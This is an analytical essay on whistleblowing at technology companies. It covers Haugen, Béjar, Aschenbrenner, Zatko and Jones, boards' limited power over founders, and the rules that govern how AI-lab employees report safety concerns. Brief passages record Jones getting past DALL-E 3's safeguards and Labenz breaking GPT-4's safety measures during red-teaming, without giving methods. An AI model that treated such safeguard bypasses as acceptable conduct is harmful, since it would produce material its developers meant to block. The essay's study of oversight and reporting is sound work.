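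There is less evidence that she complained about the research that made her famous. In *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), the U.S. Senate Commerce Committee's official record of her testimony, Senator Edward Markey asked whether she had raised the research on teenagers with her supervisors. She replied that she had not worked on teenage mental health and that anyone in the company could read the research. Her reply doesn't quite answer the question, but it suggests that she had not raised it. She may have seen little point in alerting managers to studies that Facebook's own researchers had written and circulated.

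AIWI says that all six of the whistleblowers it names tried internal channels first. This is true of Haugen if any complaint to a manager counts, but probably not if the complaint has to be about what she later disclosed.

Her colleagues had been more direct. According to Haugen, data scientists had raised the harms for years and proposed fixes that did not require deleting posts, such as making people open a link before sharing it. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, employees vented on an internal message board. One asked whether they hadn't "had enough time to figure out how to manage discourse without enabling violence". When another defended the leadership, a colleague replied that staff had been watching its "wishy-washy actions" for years. So many people had said these things openly that another internal complaint would have told management very little.

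### Why she expected nothing to change

Some of Haugen's documents concerned Zuckerberg's own decisions. She testified that in April 2020 staff gave him a list of "soft interventions", changes that would slow the spread of harmful posts without removing them. One was to drop a ranking factor called downstream MSI. MSI, or "meaningful social interactions", was Facebook's measure of comments, shares and similar reactions, and the downstream version favoured posts likely to set off more of them as they spread. Internal research had linked this factor to hate speech, misinformation and violent content.

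Zuckerberg declined to drop it if that would reduce overall MSI, even in countries at risk of violence. Haugen said she and Jeff Horwitz, the *Journal* reporter, read the minutes together and struggled to understand why. Their best theory was that employees' bonuses depended on MSI, though she stressed that this was only their interpretation.

If her account is right, Zuckerberg made his choice despite knowing the findings, so another report to him would probably have been futile. But she also told the UK Parliament that she did not know whether all the necessary information got very high up in the company, and that good news travelled upwards more easily than bad. In that case, a report that bypassed the managers might have been useful. The independent directors also may not have known what Zuckerberg knew.

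Haugen also said, in a written answer to Senator John Thune, that she had known of no way to reach anyone who could consider her concerns "reliably or independently". She wrote that a bus driver would find a telephone number for safety concerns in the break room. But she doubted that even if Facebook had an internal mechanism, employees like her would have trusted it, given the company's record of ignoring the public good.

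Fear was also part of the reason. Haugen said it was clear from her first day of orientation that anyone who raised concerns risked being called a traitor to the "Facebook family". In her prepared testimony, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (Haugen, 2021), she wrote that Facebook had "infinite resources, which it could use to destroy me". Yet she went on national television under her own name five months after leaving. Fear may explain why she waited until she had left and was anonymous at first, but it is a poor explanation for why she chose the press and Congress over a private letter to a director.

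A private letter to the board also could not have achieved some of what Haugen wanted. While promoting her memoir, *The Power of One*, she argued in WBUR's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's quest to make the internet safer* (2023) that people deserve to know the risks of the products they use. She had asked senators for a dedicated regulator and for laws that would force Facebook to disclose its research. Even if a director had read every page she copied and quietly fixed half the problems, the public would still not have had that information.

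### Could the directors have overruled Zuckerberg?

Zuckerberg controlled Facebook through its two classes of shares. At the start of 2021, the company had roughly 2.4 billion Class A shares, with one vote each, and 440 million Class B shares, with ten votes each. Zuckerberg held most of the Class B shares.

| | Shares | Votes per share | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 2.4 billion | 1 | 2.4 billion |
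| Class B | 0.44 billion | 10 | 4.4 billion |
| All shares | 2.84 billion | | 6.8 billion |

A majority was therefore just over 3.4 billion votes, which someone could reach with about 340 million Class B shares, or 12% of the company's shares. Haugen told senators that Zuckerberg had over 55% of the votes, which was enough to outvote all the other shareholders combined.

Facebook's directors had the power to dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he held 55% of the shareholder votes. He could have replaced every director who opposed him by the next annual election, and the new directors could have reappointed him.

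In the model used for OpenAI's 2023 crisis, the chance that a board's decision would survive (*s*) depended on how staff and Microsoft reacted. At Facebook, *s* was close to zero for any decision Zuckerberg was determined to reverse, whatever the staff thought. Directors who understand this have less reason to act, so the chance that they act at all (*a*) probably falls too.

Directors on such a board can still ask awkward questions, commission an investigation or resign in public, and a founder may give way on matters he does not care much about. They might have acted on a complaint about staffing in counterespionage, but a proposal to rank posts differently would have been much harder to get adopted if it meant slower growth.

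Haugen said, "There is no one currently holding Mark accountable but himself." But she did not mention approaching any of Facebook's directors in her Senate testimony, her written answers or her 60 Minutes interview, and no senator asked whether she had. She said she knew of nobody independent to tell, but the public record does not show whether she had considered the directors and ruled them out or had never thought of them.

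Facebook's board of directors is separate from its Oversight Board, which the company created to review its decisions about what users may post. The Oversight Board does not choose the chief executive, and Senator Ben Ray Luján pointed out at the hearing that Facebook had not created it to hear employees' concerns. Haugen called it "as blind as the public" because it could not see the company's data. She told British legislators that Facebook had lied to it about XCheck, the programme that gave about 5 million prominent users special treatment. She was due to meet the Oversight Board after going public, but that meeting would not have put her concerns before the directors.

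Zuckerberg could vote out a board that overruled him. If Anthropic's proposed arrangement holds, its co-founders could not simply do the same, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust would elect most of the directors.

### Facebook's reply

Facebook rejected the claim that it put profit before safety. It told 60 Minutes that its teams had to balance free expression against safety every day, and that "to suggest we encourage bad content and do nothing is just not true". Before the broadcast, Facebook vice-president Nick Clegg said the company could not control everything people posted, according to CNN's *'We need to admit reality,' Facebook whistleblower says* (2021). Zuckerberg defended the company in a post hours after the Senate hearing, according to McGregor's *Mark Zuckerberg says he's 'proud of everything' Facebook does* (2021).

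After Haugen testified in London, Facebook said it had spent $13 billion on safety and security since 2016. It also said it wanted regulation so that companies like it "aren't making these decisions on our own", as FOX 10 Phoenix's *Facebook whistleblower says platform making online hate worse* (2021) reports. Haugen countered that such spending figures mean little unless one knows how much a safe platform would cost.

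Haugen's main complaint was that Facebook rejected changes that would reduce growth even slightly. She accepted that it spent money on safety and employed conscientious people, so the company did not answer this complaint by denying that it had done nothing.

During the hearing, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone wrote that Haugen had not worked on child safety or Instagram and had no direct knowledge of those subjects from her job. She had said much the same several times. Her lack of direct knowledge limits what she could say about how executives responded to the research on teenagers, but it does not affect what the researchers found.

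### Arturo Béjar wrote to the executives first

Arturo Béjar had the access that Haugen lacked. He led engineering work on user safety at Facebook until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram, after his teenage daughter received unwanted sexual advances on the platform. On October 5, 2021, the day Haugen testified to the Senate, he emailed Zuckerberg, Instagram's head Adam Mosseri, and senior executives Sheryl Sandberg and Chris Cox.

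Béjar told them there was a critical gap in how the company approached harm. Facebook mainly measured how often people saw posts that broke its rules, while he and his colleagues had surveyed users about their experiences. About one in eight users under 16 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous week. Many of these messages broke no rule, so the company's usual figures missed them.

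Béjar told another Senate subcommittee in November 2023 that Zuckerberg never replied. He said Sandberg was sympathetic about his daughter and Mosseri met him, but the company did not make the changes he wanted. Meta answered that it worked on young people's safety every day and had introduced more than 30 tools for teenagers and their families.

Zuckerberg and Sandberg were both directors at the time, so Béjar's own words reached two members of the board. But both were also executives responsible for the product he was criticising, and he does not seem to have written to an independent director. His timing was also bad, since he sent the email on one of the worst days in the company's history. Even so, he had better data on the subject than Haugen and far better access, and he waited two years before testifying. That he still achieved little makes her pessimism look reasonable.

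### An unresponsive company or an unremovable founder?

Haugen may have expected an internal report to fail because of Zuckerberg's voting control or because of how Facebook worked more generally, and her evidence supports both explanations. She said Zuckerberg had final responsibility, but she also said that Facebook let metrics determine its decisions, with thousands of employees trying to raise the same numbers and nobody clearly responsible for the result. Removing Zuckerberg's extra votes would not have changed the bonuses that rewarded employees for raising those numbers.

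Independent directors might not have changed much either. Haugen told the UK Parliament that Facebook's legal duty to its shareholders pushed it towards short-term growth, and a board elected by ordinary shareholders would have the same duty. But she also believed a safer Facebook would be more profitable in ten years, an argument patient directors could have accepted. The surveys of federal workers show that employees can expect inaction even where no founder is in control. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison with a similar company that had the same problems but no controlling shareholder.

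Haugen relied on legal help that many AI researchers do not have. Her lawyers included John Tye, founder of the legal group Whistleblower Aid, who explained the case to CBS News. A listed company may not mislead its investors, so her lawyers compared Facebook's public statements with its internal research and reported the discrepancies to the SEC. Tye said that under the Dodd-Frank Act, no company can forbid its employees from giving internal documents to the SEC. That protection does not cover giving the same documents to a newspaper.

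Haugen said she could not have made such a complaint to the SEC at a private company like TikTok. This is slightly overstated, because American securities fraud law also covers private companies that sell shares to investors. But a listed company has to publish much more about its risks, so employees have more statements to check against internal documents. If Anthropic completes its listing, an employee who thinks it has misled investors about a danger could file a similar complaint. They would not have those grounds, though, if they thought the company had described the danger honestly and gone ahead anyway.

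## What happened when technology employees did write to the board?

Haugen never said whether she had considered approaching Facebook's directors, but at least three technology employees took their concerns to a board. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave members of OpenAI's board a memo about weak security. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's head of security, briefed its board. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, wrote to the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft about an image generator. Some directors seem to have listened, but OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, Twitter fired Zatko, and Microsoft kept selling the product that Jones wanted withdrawn.

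### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's Superalignment team soon after it started in 2023. That year he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its main algorithmic secrets or its model weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of a model. He described what happened next in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the source for most of this account.

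He first showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of OpenAI's leaders, who mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later the company had what he called a major security incident, and he shared the memo with "a couple of board members". He did not name them or give a date, so it is unclear whether they were among the directors who dismissed Altman that November or served on the board that followed.

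The directors apparently pressed OpenAI's leaders about security. Within days, Aschenbrenner said, the leaders made it clear they were very unhappy with him, and HR gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He also said someone in HR told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. He admitted that he had probably not been at his most diplomatic.

OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. It mainly alleged that he had leaked a document of ideas about future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said that staff did this all the time and that he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sending it. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought the line was harmless because OpenAI had already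 announced a four-year plan for the Superalignment team. The October 2026 dismissals led to a similar dispute about what staff may share with outsiders.

OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming about who had received the document and of discussing policy with outsiders in a way it disliked. He said that before he was dismissed, a lawyer asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company and what he had been doing during the November 2023 crisis. He was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter calling for the directors to resign.

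He said that the memo contributed to his firing, which is a narrower claim than the title of Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* suggests. By his account, the company told him that it was firing him for the leak instead of giving him a warning because he had already been warned about the memo.

OpenAI denies even that. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a *New York Times* report. The two versions are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI distinguishes raising the concern from taking it to directors. An official warning normally leaves a written record, so OpenAI could probably settle the point by releasing that record.

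The security incident has also caused some confusion. The *Times* reported that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and stole details of its technology from an online discussion forum. Executives told staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* (2024) quotes a fuller statement in which Bourgeois said OpenAI had dealt with the incident and informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined the company.

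If that is right, the hack cannot be the incident that led him to contact the directors, because he was already an employee when that incident happened. A footnote to the transcript of his interview also corrects an earlier link to the wrong incident. OpenAI's statement about the hack may therefore be accurate but not address his account of what happened later.

Aschenbrenner turned down close to $1 million in equity because he did not want to sign the agreement that came with it. Fortune (2025) reports that he then published a widely read essay about the future of AI and started a hedge fund based on its ideas. Dismissal did not ruin him, but very few researchers could do what he did.

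If his account is accurate, it is the best evidence that OpenAI employees had reason to fear the board channel in particular. OpenAI's leaders mostly called the memo helpful when he showed it to them, and HR warned him only after directors had seen it. In the model of fear used earlier, this would raise *q₁*, the chance of retaliation for writing to the board, and make going public look less dangerous by comparison. His interview appeared the same week as the Right to Warn letter, so current employees would have heard his story just as their colleagues were asking for a safe way to reach the board.

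### Peiter Zatko and the board papers at Twitter

Zatko had far more access to directors than Aschenbrenner did. Twitter's founder and chief executive, Jack Dorsey, hired him in 2020 after teenage hackers took over the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and Elon Musk (Dillon, 2022). Zatko, a well-known hacker who goes by Mudge, joined the senior executive team.

*Protected & Sensitive Whistleblower Disclosure* (Whistleblower Aid, 2022) gives the most detailed account of his dealings with the board. His lawyers sent this complaint to the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department in July of that year. Whistleblower Aid, which also helped Haugen, wrote it to make his case, and the public version redacts the directors' names and many other passages. The claims below about events inside Twitter come from this complaint unless another source is named.

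Zatko found that about 46% of Twitter's full-time employees had privileged access to the systems and data behind the live service, with almost no record of what they did there. Engineers also did not know whether they could restart Twitter if all its data centres went down at once, even briefly. He presented these findings to the other executives in February 2021, about a week before a board meeting.

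After that presentation, Zatko was told not to send the directors his detailed written report and to give them his findings only orally and at a high level. He found this odd but complied because he was new. His lawyers believed that a staff lawyer had passed on the instruction for Twitter's general counsel. They also wrote that some executives preferred an uninformed board because it would leave them alone, although Dorsey had always encouraged Zatko to be honest with the directors. If so, people below a chief executive can keep information out of the board's papers even when he wants the directors to know it.

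The oral briefing had some effect. Zatko told the directors about the 46% and about the data centres. When the data centres came close to failing that spring, one director asked whether this wasn't "exactly what Mudge warned us about". Around May, Zatko made sure the board's Risk Committee received accurate figures on a standard process for developing and testing software, which the FTC had required since 2011. Twitter had only a template for the process, introduced in about 8% to 12% of projects. One director, who had heard for years that the work was nearly complete, was furious.

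Afterwards an executive phoned Zatko to say that he and Parag Agrawal, then the chief technology officer, were upset that Zatko had given the committee this information. Agrawal had been responsible for much of Twitter's technology for years, so the figures reflected badly on him. Agrawal became chief executive at the end of November.

Two weeks later, Zatko told Agrawal that the papers for the Risk Committee's meeting on December 16 were misleading, but Agrawal said they would go to the committee unchanged. The table shows what Zatko thought was wrong with them.

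| Subject | What the committee's papers showed | What Zatko said was true |
|---|---|---|
| Employee computers | 92% had security software installed | The software was reporting that about a third of the computers were critically insecure |
| Access to live systems | A falling trend, drawn from a small part of the data | 51% of full-time employees had privileged access, up from 46% in February |
| Causes of security incidents | Access problems caused 7% | Access problems caused about 60% |

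The 92% figure may well have been correct, but it measured whether the software was there, not what it had found. During the meeting, one employee messaged another, "This is not accurate." The other asked whether the first was going to clarify, and complained about the prospect of explaining it all again next quarter. A director who remembered the 46% from February could have asked for the same number again. Boards that rely on managers' papers can protect themselves a little by asking for the same measurement at every meeting, so nobody can switch to a more flattering one.

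On January 4, 2022, Zatko sent an email calling the December meeting "at worst fraudulent". Twitter's chief compliance officer began investigating his allegations. His lawyers wrote that when he tried to correct the record, a director interrupted and would not let him give the facts. They also told Good Morning America that he had clashed over these issues with Agrawal and Omid Kordestani, a Twitter board member. Agrawal fired him on January 19.

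Within hours, the compliance officer emailed Zatko to ask for his corrections, and did so at least five times in the next eight days. Zatko wrote directly to one director on February 2. In mid-February he sent a 27-page report to two directors, after at least 150 hours of unpaid work without access to Twitter's systems. His lawyers wrote that the Risk Committee then held an emergency meeting, but they made this claim "on information and belief", meaning that they believed it without knowing it firsthand. They did not report what the committee decided.

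In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to senators, Zatko (2022) said he had also told Twitter's new security chief how he planned to fix the problems. He said that when he left, Twitter immediately abandoned his project to track employees' informal contacts with government officials. The other executives had approved and funded the project, and the board had heard about it.

Zatko and his lawyers compared his decision to contact the agencies with the way security researchers handle a software flaw. Researchers first tell the company privately, so that it can fix the flaw before criminals learn of it. If the company won't fix it, they have to decide whether warning users is worth the risk of also informing criminals. Zatko thought he had completed the private stage after 14 months of trying from inside the company. The *Washington Post* obtained the complaint and reported on it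 in August 2022, along with CNN, according to the Associated Press.

Twitter said it had fired Zatko for "ineffective leadership and poor performance", and called his complaint "opportunistic" and full of inaccuracies. The company was then in a legal fight with Elon Musk over his attempt to buy it, and Zatko's claims about fake accounts were useful to Musk. Zatko's lawyers had already said that he began preparing the complaint in early March, before Musk had shown any interest in buying Twitter.

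Twitter repeated its criticism after Zatko testified to the Senate that September, but IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the company did not identify which allegations were wrong. *Data Security at Risk* (2022), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official page for the hearing, includes the complaint and its exhibits, so Twitter had plenty of specific material to dispute. Zatko may have been a bad manager, and poor performance might explain his dismissal, but that would not show that the December papers were accurate.

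### Shane Jones's letters to two boards

Jones led a software engineering team at Microsoft and tested AI products in his own research. In early December 2023 he found a way around some of the safeguards in DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer. He soon decided the problems went much deeper than one vulnerability. Copilot Designer sometimes produced sexualised pictures of women from innocent requests. When he typed only "car accident", one of the results showed a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of a car.

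In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, a letter to Microsoft's board with copies of his earlier letters attached, Jones (2024) says he reported the vulnerability to Microsoft, which instructed him to report it to OpenAI himself. He did, and on December 14 he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's directors to suspend DALL-E 3. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board.

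Jones promptly told Microsoft about the post. His manager soon told him that the legal department wanted it deleted at once and would email him an explanation. Jones deleted it but says the explanation never came, despite repeated requests. Nearly three months later, he still did not know whether Microsoft had given the letter to OpenAI's board. Microsoft's lawyers may simply have objected to an employee publicly attacking an important partner's product. But if nobody passed the letter on, they also stopped a safety warning from reaching the board.

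He then wrote to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general on January 30, 2024, and met staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. In February he posted a detailed warning on an internal Microsoft forum for reaching senior leaders, and it received more than 70,000 views. He also met the managers responsible for Copilot Designer. He asked Microsoft to withdraw the product, and when it refused, he suggested adding warnings and raising the Android app's age rating, which Microsoft had set as suitable for everyone.

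Part of his complaint was about the reporting system. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI took reports at an email address that went to five employees. Jones received no tracking number and knew of no deadline for an answer. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the people who ran it. Jones had expected something closer to Microsoft's system for cybersecurity threats, which he considered robust.

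On March 6 he finally emailed his own company's board, writing to its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, whose members were Penny Pritzker, Reid Hoffman, John Stanton and Emma Walmsley. He asked for independent investigations into the legal department's demand and the decision to keep marketing the product without disclosing its risks, and for an independent review of how Microsoft handled reports about AI. He included a link to more than 200 worrying images.

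The same day, Jones wrote to the chair of the FTC, and ABC 17 News' *Microsoft employee* reports that he posted that letter on LinkedIn. Fortune (2024) reports that the FTC confirmed receiving the letter but would not comment further. It is not clear whether Microsoft's committee replied or investigated, but it had no chance to respond before the dispute became public.

Microsoft said publicly that it had "established robust internal reporting channels" to investigate and fix any issues. Jones quoted this claim to dispute it, and he gave specific, checkable reasons for doubting it, including the number of people who received the emails. His experience does not prove that other reports went as badly.

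Jones still worked at Microsoft when he wrote to its board, and he did not allege that the company had demoted him or cut his pay. According to AIWI, Microsoft never took Copilot Designer off the market but has since updated some of its safety features, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem. AIWI attributes the updates and the acknowledgment to his appeals to the FTC and the Senate.

### Did the directors hear them, and did it help?

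Of the three, only Aschenbrenner is known to have privately given directors his full written argument while still an employee. Zatko could speak to directors every quarter, but other executives influenced what the board read, and his own long report reached two directors only after he had lost his job. Jones wrote to Microsoft's committee in his own words, but companies often have staff open directors' mail, and he may not have known who would read his letter first.

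| | First contact with directors | First public disclosure | Reported effect before publicity | Reported effect after publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Private memo, a few weeks after he wrote it in 2023 | June 2024 | Directors questioned executives about security | No change clearly linked to him |
| Zatko | Oral briefing, February 2021 | August 2022 | Directors objected to misleading reports; possibly an emergency meeting | A Senate hearing |
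| Jones | Open letter to OpenAI's board, December 2023; email to Microsoft's, March 2024 | December 2023 | None | Some safety features updated |

In the first two cases, the difficulty arose after directors reacted. A conscientious director who receives a worrying memo will usually ask the executives about it, because they know the answer. But they may also be the people criticised in the memo, and they learn from the question that somebody has gone over their heads. OpenAI's leaders had already read Aschenbrenner's memo, so they would have known at once who had sent it to the board. When Sutskever complained about Altman in 2023, the directors avoided this problem by keeping the memo from Altman.

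Directors could also protect employees by asking an outside expert to check the claim, or by raising the question with management as part of a routine review. Both take longer, and neither helps much when only one person could have known the facts. But without precautions like these, even a board that takes a concern seriously may get the employee into trouble.

Publicity did not clearly work better for Aschenbrenner. OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and added Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board in June. Nakasone had the kind of expertise that Aschenbrenner's memo implied the company needed. But OpenAI created the committee before Aschenbrenner's interview, and nobody has shown that either decision had anything to do with him. OpenAI's head of security told the *Times* that the company began investing in security years before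 ChatGPT.

Zatko was more confident that outside pressure mattered. He told senators that Twitter investigated problems and paid for fixes mainly after the problems had become public and attracted bad press. In his experience, one-off fines did little to change the company's priorities, while continuing fines tied to revenue, or losing access to a market, did much more. His account does not describe Twitter's board imposing similar consequences on its own managers, though a board could in theory do so.

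He also achieved a fair amount at Twitter before the dispute became public. By his lawyers' account, he built a privacy engineering team and oversaw a cut in the backlog of user safety cases from more than a million to about 200,000. He could do this because he had staff and a budget, which most people who report a safety concern lack.

We can't tell from Jones's case whether a private letter to Microsoft's directors would have worked, because he contacted them and the FTC on the same day. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's October 2026 letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies doesn't show whether a private letter would work either, because they also published it. But Jones went to Congress more than a month before he went to his own board, which suggests that he didn't think of Microsoft's directors as obvious people to tell about a safety problem.

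### Reports that worked are hard to find

If directors receive a complaint, fix the problem and don't punish the employee, the public usually doesn't hear about it. The employee has no reason to call a reporter, and the company has good reasons to keep the matter confidential. Aschenbrenner, Zatko and Jones are known because their reports went badly, so their cases are better evidence of how a report to a board can fail than of how often that happens.

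For a rough sense of how large this effect could be, suppose directors receive 100 reports and resolve 70 of them. Suppose 1% of the resolved reports become public, compared with 20% of the unresolved ones. On average, outsiders would then hear about 0.7 successes and 6 failures. About 90% of the public cases would be failures, even though directors had resolved most of the reports.

The table compares this with a much worse set of boards that resolve only 10 reports in 100. All the numbers are invented.

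| Reports resolved | Visible successes | Visible failures | Share of visible cases that failed | Chance that three visible cases all failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 0.7 | 6 | 90% | 72% |
| 10 of 100 | 0.1 | 18 | 99% | 98% |

Three known failures are about 1.4 times as likely with the bad boards as with the good ones, so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should end up only about 58% confident that boards are bad. This result depends on failures being far easier to see than successes. The difference in visibility would be smaller if many employees whom the board ignored gave up quietly, or signed agreements that stopped them from talking, as people leaving OpenAI did until 2024.

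Public disclosures have the opposite bias, because people soon forget the ones that achieve nothing. Comparing well-known leaks with well-known reports to boards therefore overstates how well going public works and understates how well writing to directors does.

Employees have to judge their own boards from much the same evidence. A researcher at OpenAI could easily have heard that Aschenbrenner received a warning for contacting directors, but would probably never hear about a colleague whose private complaint led to a fix. Many employees could therefore distrust a board that usually handles reports well. Companies could correct this by publishing anonymized yearly figures on how many reports reached directors and what came of them.

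## Do employees know the internal route, and does it cover what worries them?

Fear or distrust can deter employees from using a reporting route only if they know it exists. AIWI's interviews and an early survey suggest that in 2025 many people at AI companies did not know of one, though AIWI has published too little about either to show how many.

### What insiders told AIWI

Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, gave the most specific figure in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast recorded in August 2025. He said that 55% of the people who answered AIWI's survey worked at a company that claimed to have a whistleblowing policy but did not know it existed or where to find it. The vast majority had received no training on it. Some were unsure whether they could take a concern to the board. Others said that if something important came up, their only option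 was to go straight to a journalist.

That last answer is direct evidence that not knowing the internal route can lead people to go to the press. But Koch did not say how many people gave that answer or how many took the survey. He mentioned about 170 governance researchers, but AIWI had consulted them separately from the survey. A figure of 55% could come from as few as 11 people, six of whom did not know. The true share could then plausibly be from about 28% to 79%. With 200 respondents, the range would be about 48% to 62%.

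The respondents may not have been typical either. AIWI recruited them through its own network as well as a public call, and people who know a whistleblowing charity probably know more about reporting than their colleagues do. That would make 55% too low. On the other hand, people who had looked for the policy and not found it had more reason than most to answer, which could make the figure too high.

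AIWI's campaign page, *AI Companies*, reports that a "large share" of the insiders it interviewed did not know or understand their company's system, but gives no numbers. One insider felt uncomfortable asking about the procedures. A former insider said that managers would automatically find out if an employee took the training on internal whistleblowing. If that is true at any company, some employees there may have chosen not to learn about the system.

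Better evidence may come from a survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part, and the questions cover awareness, barriers to speaking up and disclosure channels. To screen out impostors, AIWI includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer. The survey was still open in June 2026, and AIWI does not appear to have published any results. On the survey page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. Nervous employees might well notice this inconsistency.

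In late 2022 Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast, was an outside tester of OpenAI's GPT-4 and found its new safety measures trivially easy to break. He says the staff he dealt with accepted testers' reports but told them almost nothing. He did not know where to take his concern, and did not think of going to the board until a friend suggested it. The director he spoke to was confident of being able to get access to GPT-4, which suggests that the director had not yet tried it. OpenAI soon removed Labenz from the programme for discussing the model with outsiders, which he admits doing.

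Labenz thinks he might have gone to the press if he had decided alone, but one suggestion from a friend was apparently enough to send him to a director instead. He was a customer, not an employee, so he would not have learned much from OpenAI's staff policies.

Awareness of the internal route has probably improved since 2025, at least among safety researchers in California. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights, according to the archived copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers can display a permanent notice at work, or send a written one every year and make sure each person acknowledges it. AIWI found no commitment to an annual notice in OpenAI's January 2026 policy, though the company may still send one. The Act does not require developers to notify employees it does not cover.

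### The campaign to publish the policies

AIWI launched its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025, when OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its whistleblowing policy. AIWI asked the others to publish theirs, and asked all of them to publish how many reports they receive, what happens to the reports, and how many whistleblowers complain of retaliation. More than 35 organisations and individuals have signed.

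Anthropic followed in December 2025 with its policy on breaches of the RSP. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only two large developers known to have published a dedicated policy, according to AIWI's January 2026 count, which seems to be the latest available. Neither publishes figures on how its system performs, although AIWI says Anthropic was the first to promise to monitor and review its own. Such figures are fairly common elsewhere. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies cited by AIWI, 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

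One AI company answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Koch told Transformer about it but would not name the company, because he was still trying to work with it. He said AIWI had offered the company help before and after the launch. The letter is not public, so the company may have objected to AIWI contacting its employees rather than to publishing a policy.

Publishing an internal policy helps employees in a small, practical way. They can presumably find the policy on the company's network, but they can read a public copy at home, without asking anyone or leaving a record at work. A lawyer or friend can also check what it leaves out.

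### Three concerns under three sets of rules

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, so she clearly counts as a covered employee under SB 53. She has three worries. Her company skipped a safety test that its own published rules require. It also cut the testing of another model from months to days, which broke no rule. Eight people told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had made the same kind of cut. Finally, she thinks the whole industry is moving too fast.

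| | Skipped test | Testing cut to days | Industry moving too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable under OpenAI's policy? | Yes, and as misconduct if somebody did it on purpose | Yes, as an AI Safety Concern | Only if she connects it to OpenAI's own products |
| Reportable under Anthropic's published policy? | Yes | No | No |
| Reportable under SB 53? | Yes, if the rule is in the framework the company publishes under the Act | Only with grounds to believe there is a catastrophic risk | No |
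| What could an investigator find? | Whether the company ran the test | Who cut the schedule and what they knew | Very little that is in dispute |

These rules best handle the skipped test. To check the claim, an investigator needs the published framework, the test records and a few interviews. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to retaliate, and SB 53 adds legal protection if the employee tells her manager or another recipient on its list. She doesn't need proof, only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the Act. If she later sues and shows that her report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

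Two months before SB 53 became law, AIWI pointed out that employees who reported a breach of a voluntary document like the RSP might have no legal protection, because the breach was not illegal. SB 53 also fixed this problem for the framework that large developers must now follow under the Act. But that framework need not be the same document as the RSP or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so an employee reporting a missing test would have to check which document contains it.

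Engineers outside the safety teams also have some protection. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which predates SB 53, protects employees who report any breach of law to the government or inside their company, and SB 53 explicitly preserves that protection for employees who report breaches of SB 53 itself. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's own whistleblower protections in late amendments, according to the California Assembly analysis.

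The shortened testing is harder to report. OpenAI lists "gaps in alignment, red-teaming, or launch processes" among its examples of AI Safety Concerns, so she could raise it internally and the company's ban on retaliation would apply. But AIWI warns that a company's policy does not normally give employees rights they can enforce in court.

Anthropic's published policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Yet Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in November 2025 that its whistleblowing policy explicitly covered credible safety concerns that break no specific policy, as well as pressure to compromise safety standards. It may have meant its unpublished policies. If so, employees might have protection that outsiders cannot confirm. OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered the same on both points, while xAI said its policy covered only breaches of law.

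To meet SB 53's standard for a catastrophic risk, she would need the kind of evidence that a longer test might have produced. Suppose a dangerous behaviour appears once in every 1,000 trials on average, and her team can run 100 trials a day. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* trials is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The team has a 99.8% chance of seeing the behaviour if it runs 6,000 trials over 60 days, but a 39% chance if it runs 500 over five days. She could easily be right that the testing was too short and still have nothing to show the Attorney General.

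She could also be wrong. Labenz noted in 2025 that outside testers had less time than he had with GPT-4 but could do more with it, because they had automated access and could use language models to judge the results. If automation let her team run 2,000 trials a day, five days would give 10,000 trials, which would almost certainly expose the behaviour as long as the automated judge recognised it. Competent people could disagree about whether automation makes up for the lost weeks. An investigator could establish who cut the schedule and what they knew, but would need to make a technical judgement to decide whether they were wrong to cut it.

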